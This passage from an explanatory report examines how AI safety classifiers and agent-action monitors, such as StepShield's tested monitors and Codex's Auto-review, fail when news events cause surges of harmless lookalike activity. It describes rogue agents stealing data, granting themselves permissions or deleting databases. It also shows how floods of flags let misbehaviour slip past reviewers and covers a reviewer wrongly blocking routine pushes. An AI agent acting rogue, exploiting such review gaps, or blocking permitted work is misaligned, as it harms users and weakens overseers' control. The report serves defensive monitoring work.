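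The companies do not offer most users a way to appeal a block. On Fable 5, Anthropic suggests editing the message and trying again, and invites users to report wrongful blocks so that it can improve the filter. In its notice on the flagged request for a demonstration, OpenAI suggested rephrasing the request or applying for verified access. Rephrasing is quick, but it helps an attacker as much as a nurse. In a September email about its cybersecurity programme, Anthropic (2026) told approved members that they could submit a form about a suspected false positive and that staff would review the specific block. People who have already verified their identity are therefore the most likely to get an individual review.

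### Retraining on the new lookalikes

Retraining is the only one of these responses that can help everyone who asks a harmless question, without requiring them to apply or complain. Its main drawback is that it is slow. If Anthropic had begun a revision on 2 May, when doctors identified hantavirus, and taken as long as it did for its August revision, the new classifier would probably have arrived in late May or June, after the first wave of headlines.

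A smaller update could be faster, since the chat service flags 4,000 lookalikes on the outbreak day and specialists could label several hundred of them in a few hours. But a classifier trained on hundreds of harmless questions about the virus and no harmful ones may learn to treat any mention of the virus as a sign that a message is harmless. Testing it on stored harmful messages would reveal only part of this problem, because none of them mention the new event.

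Developers can partly prepare a classifier before an event by writing harmless and harmful questions about many pathogens and kinds of software flaw, including obscure ones. They can then train it to tell the harmful questions from the harmless ones, whichever pathogen or flaw is in the news.

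## Monitors that watch AI agents

A monitor judges the sequence of actions an AI agent takes, such as commands, file edits, payments and emails, whereas a chat filter judges what a person writes. Whether one action is harmful can depend on the actions around it. For example, an agent that reads a stored password may be about to replace it or to send it to a stranger.

World events change what agents do as well as what people ask. On the night of the PHP2Shell patches, an administrator could have told an agent to update every server in the company. The agent would have logged in to many machines, changed their settings and restarted them, much as an intruder might. When a war begins, a company may have its agents copy records to another country for safekeeping, which resembles data theft. In an outbreak, a hospital's agents may place large orders with new suppliers, which resembles payment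 fraud.

Small teams of people often review the agent work that monitors flag. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, point out that AI systems quickly produce more code than people can check thoroughly. Serious misbehaviour is very rare, so nearly all the work these teams could review is honest.

### What StepShield measured

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested monitors on records of coding agents at work. They call an agent rogue if it departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm, for example by stealing data, giving itself extra permissions or deleting a database. They collected 127 incident patterns from their own experience with deployed agents, from security databases and from published reports of AI failures. Language models then wrote two runs for each pattern, one in which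 the agent completes the task honestly and one in which it goes rogue at a known step. Annotators with security backgrounds checked every run.

The two runs in each pair had the same task, and the honest run was designed to resemble the other, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by recognising a risky subject. Each monitor read a run one step at a time, before each step took effect, and only its first flag counted.

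| Monitor | Rogue runs flagged | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with safety instructions | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Rules in 23 categories, such as no contact with unapproved websites | 24.1% | 25.0% |
| Text patterns first, then the language model for uncertain steps | 75.9% | 44.4% |

The combined monitor did worse than the language model alone because any confident result from the text patterns was final. In the two-stage filter that Anthropic ran on Claude traffic, by contrast, the first stage could not refuse anything by itself.

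The figures come from 216 runs, 108 rogue and 108 honest. The language model flagged 103 of the rogue runs and 6 of the honest ones. With so few runs, its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%.

On this evenly divided set, the language model's precision is 94%. The researchers project it to 60% for a larger test set of 7,935 runs, of which 8.1% are rogue. They consider 8.1% realistic and even conservative, because agents misbehaved far more often in several other benchmarks. But those benchmarks set out to provoke failures, and Felicia and colleagues themselves write that real rogue events are too rare for statistical evaluation. If one run in a thousand were rogue, precision would be

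(95.4% × 0.1%) / (95.4% × 0.1% + 5.6% × 99.9%) = 1.7%.

Reviewers would then see about 59 honest runs for every rogue one. To keep precision at 60%, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.06%.

The 5.6% false-positive rate may overstate the rate in everyday work, since most tasks don't resemble a security incident as closely as these do. It may also understate the rate for longer sessions, because these runs average only about 13 steps. If each honest step had the same independent chance of a flag, that chance would be about 0.45%, and a session of 200 steps would have a 60% chance of at least one flag. Real flags probably cluster in certain sessions, which would make the 60% figure lower. A false-positive rate per session is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the sessions are.

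The researchers also measured timing, because a flag that arrives after the damage is of limited use. Of the rogue runs that the language model flagged, it flagged 89% at the harmful step or within the next three steps, which is about 85% of all rogue runs. The share was 100% for destructive actions, 78% for data theft and 72% for gaining extra permissions, although each category had only about 18 rogue runs. About 7% of the detections were flags on harmless steps in runs that only later turned rogue.

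### When flags outnumber reviewers

Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are bad. A monitor flags 90% of the bad sessions and 0.5% of the rest, and reviewers can check 600 flags a day. Then someone discloses a serious software flaw, and 10% of the sessions become emergency patching. The monitor flags 10% of these patching sessions. The number of bad sessions stays the same.

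| | Normal day | Patching day |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless ordinary sessions flagged | 500 | 450 |
| Harmless patching sessions flagged | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total flags | 509 | 1,459 |
| Flags that reviewers can check | 509 | 600 |
| Bad sessions caught, if reviewers pick at random | 9 | about 4 |

On the patching day, reviewers can check 41% of the flags, so they find 41% of the nine flagged bad sessions. The share of all bad sessions they catch falls from 90% to 37%. The unchanged monitor still has a true-positive rate of 90%, and the agents are behaving no worse than before.

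In the chat service example, a surge of lookalikes caused more wrongful blocks but didn't help attackers, because the filter decided on each message separately. In a review queue, false flags take reviewers' time away from true ones, so a surge of harmless work also causes misses.

Reviewers could instead keep every flag and check them in order of arrival. They would see all nine bad sessions from each day, but late. After five days of patching, 4,295 flags would be waiting, and a new flag would wait about a week for review. Once the surge ended, the team would have only 91 spare reviews a day, so clearing the backlog would take 47 days.

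The company could also hold every flagged action until someone has reviewed it. This would keep bad sessions from doing damage while they waited, but it would also delay a thousand patching sessions a day, leaving servers open to attack in the meantime.

### Agents that react together

The figure of 1,000 extra flags is an average, and the actual number could be much higher or lower. If thousands of agents run the same model and follow the same published instructions for installing a patch, their commands will be nearly identical, and a monitor may flag almost all of them or almost none. This is less likely with a chatbot's filter, because people word their questions about a new flaw in different ways and the filter flags only some of them.

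If the 10,000 patching sessions were independent, the number of flags would usually be within about 60 of 1,000. If they instead followed ten sets of instructions, with 1,000 sessions each, and the monitor had a 10% chance of flagging every session in a given set, the average would still be 1,000. But there would be a 35% chance of no extra flags and a 26% chance of at least 2,000. A company that hired only enough reviewers for the average could therefore have far too few.

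Labels are also less informative when sessions are similar. If a reviewer checks 50 patching sessions that all followed the same set of instructions, the company learns a lot about that set and almost nothing about the other nine, so it should sample sessions from every set.

The repetition can also save work, because a reviewer who has carefully checked one set of instructions could clear the other flags for identical commands. Ten such decisions might remove most of the surge. The exemption has to be narrow, covering only exact commands and the official patch file, because a bad session may also contain patching. This is a proposal, but OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes an existing, weaker version, a setting in the company's coding agent, Codex, that lets a user approve a type of action for the rest of a session.

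### The automatic reviewer in Codex

A second AI can also relieve human reviewers by handling approvals. OpenAI's Codex normally runs inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs permission to act outside it. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, a separate agent that approves or denies these requests in place of the user, based on what the user wants, the security policy and the likely effects of the action.

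*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from use inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four denials Codex continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

To check for wrongful denials, the researchers tested the reviewer on requests that people had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. Its false-positive rate was 0.9% if all the human approvals were correct. Some probably weren't, since the same article describes users approving commands they don't fully understand, out of inexperience or fatigue.

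The company's traffic contained too few dangerous requests to measure how often the reviewer missed them, so the researchers added artificial ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the cases in which an overeager agent was about to do damage, and 99.3% of cases in the main categories where planted instructions had misdirected an agent. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a true-positive rate of 90.3% and a false-positive rate of 0.9% would give a precision of about 9%. Such low precision is more tolerable here than in a queue for human reviewers, because Codex often finds another way to continue after a denial.

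A reviewer can approve 99% of requests overall and still often block one kind of work. Suppose 18 of the 720 requests were to deploy new software, and the reviewer denied 20% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It would deny about seven requests in total, or 1%. On a day when everyone is installing a patch, deployments would make up a much larger share of requests, and the overall denial rate would rise toward 20%.

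### The July 2026 update

*The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, an article on a website about Codex, reports that the reviewer began blocking several kinds of routine work after version 0.144.0 gave it new instructions on 9 July. ("Guardian" is the reviewer's name in the program's code.) The reviewer reportedly treated ordinary code pushes, which upload a developer's changes to a private repository, as data theft. The article also describes similar mistakes with publishing software packages and with credential rotation, the routine replacement of passwords and keys. OpenAI withdrew the new instructions four days later in version 0.144.2.

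OpenAI confirmed the withdrawal in its release note, as quoted in the article. The company restored the reviewer's earlier policy after "rolling back a prompting regression", meaning that a change to the instructions had made something worse. OpenAI didn't identify any wrongly flagged actions in the note, or even say that the problem was too many flags.

The evidence for the list of actions is weaker. For the code pushes, the article cites only the release notes of the version that introduced the fault, which are unlikely to contain complaints about it. It gives no source for the other two actions. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026) confirms the release date, but its summary of the changes doesn't mention the reviewer.

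The list is still plausible because the actions on it resemble those the reviewer is supposed to stop. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* names sending secrets or private data to untrusted destinations, probing for credentials, weakening security, and destructive actions. A code push sends data out of the sandbox, and credential rotation means reading and replacing secrets. Publishing a package puts new code on other people's computers, as a supply-chain attack does.

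A new version of the monitor, rather than a change in the world, caused the incident, so it isn't a case of prior shift. It does suggest which ordinary actions a monitor can easily mistake for harmful ones, and developers responding to a software flaw take many of these actions. They push the fix, publish a corrected package and replace any keys that an intruder may have copied. The faulty version was in use for four days in July. If it had come out just before PHP2Shell, it would probably have blocked many more people, when delays would have been most harmful.

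Wrongful denials do more damage when they come close together. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex interrupts an agent's turn, its work on one instruction, after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. If each request had an independent 1% chance of denial, the three-in-a-row rule would interrupt about 2 in every 100,000 turns of 20 requests. If a surge of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones raised the chance to 30%, the rule would interrupt 31% of those turns. In practice, denials would be even more likely to come in a row, because an agent that replaces the keys on 20 servers makes 20 similar requests.

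Users may stop using a monitor that interrupts them too often. Trębacz and colleagues report that frequent approval requests in the older system led some people to switch to a mode without a sandbox. A sizable minority of users at OpenAI had written exceptions that allowed any command beginning with "python". An exception written in a hurry during an emergency can remain in place long afterwards, and the monitor then misses more than it did before the event.

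### What carries over from chat filters

Base-rate arithmetic is the same for agents, and labelling a random sample of current flags is still the most dependable way to learn what has changed. The company in the example already pays for 600 reviews a day. If it used 100 of them on randomly chosen flags, the sample on the patching day would contain about 69 harmless patching sessions and probably no more than one or two bad ones. That would show that harmless work had caused the surge.

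Estimating the base rate without labels fails here as it did for the chat service. With the old error rates, the two-class formula would estimate about 1,070 bad sessions on the patching day instead of 10. An alarm on the monitor's scores would detect the surge, but the operator should base it on sessions instead of single actions. Two hundred actions from one session are not independent evidence, so an alarm that counted them separately would go off too often.

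Labelled examples of real misbehaviour are even scarcer than examples of harmful chat messages. To measure a true-positive rate of 90% to within 5 percentage points, the company would need about 138 bad sessions, which would take two weeks to collect if reviewers found every one. Artificial cases can make up for the shortage, as they do in StepShield and OpenAI's tests, but they measure only how well a monitor catches the kinds of misbehaviour its developers thought of.

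Stored records are also less useful for evaluating a new threshold for agents than for a chat service. A chat service can rescore yesterday's messages and count how many the new threshold would have blocked, because most of those messages would have arrived anyway. But a block changes what an agent does next. In OpenAI's sample, the agent found another way to continue after four of the seven denials, and records of unblocked sessions would not have contained those later steps. Ray shows mathematically that when blocks change an agent's behavior, scores from agents that ran without blocking may not reveal the true trade-off between wrongful blocks and misses. The operator has to rerun the tasks with the new threshold, as Ray did in some of the experiments.

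Conformal guarantees have a similar weakness, because old labelled examples may no longer resemble new actions if the agents have changed or earlier blocks have affected their behaviour.

A company can change all its agents overnight by replacing the model behind them. The new model may use different commands for the same job, and the monitor may be more likely to flag them. The monitor may also change at the same time. *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144*, by sayan-oai, describes a single update to Codex, prepared in July 2026, that covered both the instructions for the GPT-5.6 model and the bundled data for the automatic reviewer. If flags had risen after such an update, no one could have told from the count alone whether the agent, the reviewer or the users' tasks had caused the rise.

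As with a chat filter, running both versions of the monitor on stored sessions isolates the monitor's effect. Giving the old and new agents the same tasks under a single monitor shows the agent's effect. If neither test shows much difference but flags on live sessions have jumped, people are probably giving the agents different work.

### Reviewing the right flags

No known public test measures how a review team copes with a surge of agent activity. The remedies below are therefore proposals, although related evidence supports some of them.

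The simplest remedy is reserve capacity. The company in the example would need 859 more reviews on the patching day. If it permanently employed enough reviewers for that day, they would be idle about two-thirds of the time. Borrowing staff from other teams is cheaper, but the obvious choice, security engineers, would be busy with the same flaw. A sensible reserve would include people whose work slows down in a software emergency, and they would need training beforehand.

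The order in which reviewers check flags can matter as much as their number. Suppose one of the ten bad sessions is a patching session and the other nine are ordinary work. The table shows how many bad sessions a team that can do 600 reviews would catch on the patching day.

| How the team uses its 600 reviews | Bad sessions caught |
|---|---|
| Flags picked at random | 3.7 |
| Highest scores first, if bad sessions tend to score highest | 6.9 |
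| Highest scores first, if harmless patching scores highest | 0 |
| Ordinary sessions first, then patching | 8.2 |
| 400 reviews for ordinary sessions, 200 for patching | 7.3 |
| A second AI clears 70% of harmless flags before people look | 8.1 |
| The same, but it clears only 30% of harmless patching flags | 5.8 |

In the second row, a higher threshold is assumed to flag 60% of the bad sessions, 2% of the patching sessions and 0.05% of the ordinary ones. In the last two rows, the second AI is assumed to wrongly clear one bad session in ten.

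Ranking flags by score helps only if bad sessions tend to score higher than harmless sessions that look suspicious because of the event. If the monitor scores emergency patching higher than real misbehaviour, ranking is worse than picking flags at random. Reviewers can test this quickly by comparing a few dozen of the highest-scoring flags with a few dozen random ones.

Reviewing flags on ordinary sessions first catches the most bad sessions in this example, but reviewers would then see only about 14% of the flags on patching sessions. Agents that install emergency patches often have unusually broad permissions, so a bad patching session could do more damage than most. Setting aside 200 reviews for patching sessions would raise the share of their flags that reviewers see to 20%, but would reduce the total number of bad sessions caught by about one a day. How to divide the reviews depends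 on how much more damage a bad patching session would do, which the company can estimate from the permissions it has granted.

Using a second AI has the best support in practice. Anthropic's two-stage filter worked on real chat traffic, and OpenAI relies on Auto-review internally. But the second model may flag the same harmless actions as the first, which is the assumption behind the last row of the table. Another risk is that the weaker stage could decide a case alone, as it could in StepShield's combined monitor.

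Some checks don't need a classifier. Ray distinguishes a rule such as a daily limit on payments to any one recipient, which a program can check exactly, from a ban on emailing personal information to strangers, which requires judging what counts as personal. An exact rule makes no statistical errors, so a change in the base rate can't make it less accurate. It can still be the wrong rule for an emergency, for example if a hospital has to pay a new supplier more than the limit. Someone should have the authority to raise the limit quickly and a duty to restore it afterwards.

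### Rehearsing a surge

An operator can find out much of this before an event. It could invent a software flaw, have agents patch it in a test environment, and run the monitor on the sessions. With a thousand honest runs, it could measure a flag rate of 10% to within about 2 percentage points. The runs should follow many different sets of instructions, because repeating one set a thousand times would show little more than how the monitor reacts to that set.

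The operator could then add artificial bad sessions and give the whole batch to its reviewers, outside the hours when they handle real flags. If it added 50 to the patching day in the example, the monitor would flag about 45, and reviewers who picked at random would find about 18, so most of the loss would come from the queue rather than the monitor. The rehearsal would also measure how fast reviewers work with three times the usual number of flags, which can't be calculated.

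StepShield's method suits rehearsing a surge because it produces an honest and a rogue version of the same task. Felicia and colleagues used it to compare monitors, not to simulate a surge, so its use in rehearsals is untested. A rehearsal also can't include the unusual features of the next event. It would be wise to rehearse several kinds of invented event, including a war in which companies move records abroad and an outbreak in which they place large orders with new suppliers, because a monitor that handles patching correctly may still wrongly flag those activities.

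The results would be most useful as a table of error rates by type of task. The operator could multiply each rate by the number of expected sessions of that type, then add up the totals. As soon as it learned that 10,000 sessions would be emergency patching, it could predict about 1,000 extra flags and call in more reviewers before the queue formed.

The published evaluations don't yet allow this calculation. StepShield had only about 18 honest runs for each kind of incident, so a single wrongful flag would change the false-positive rate for that kind by nearly 6 percentage points. OpenAI's results for Auto-review distinguish several kinds of danger but give one approval rate for all users' work. OpenAI could use its usage records to calculate separate approval rates for code pushes, package publishing and credential rotation. Comparing these rates before each release could catch a fault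 like the one reported in July.
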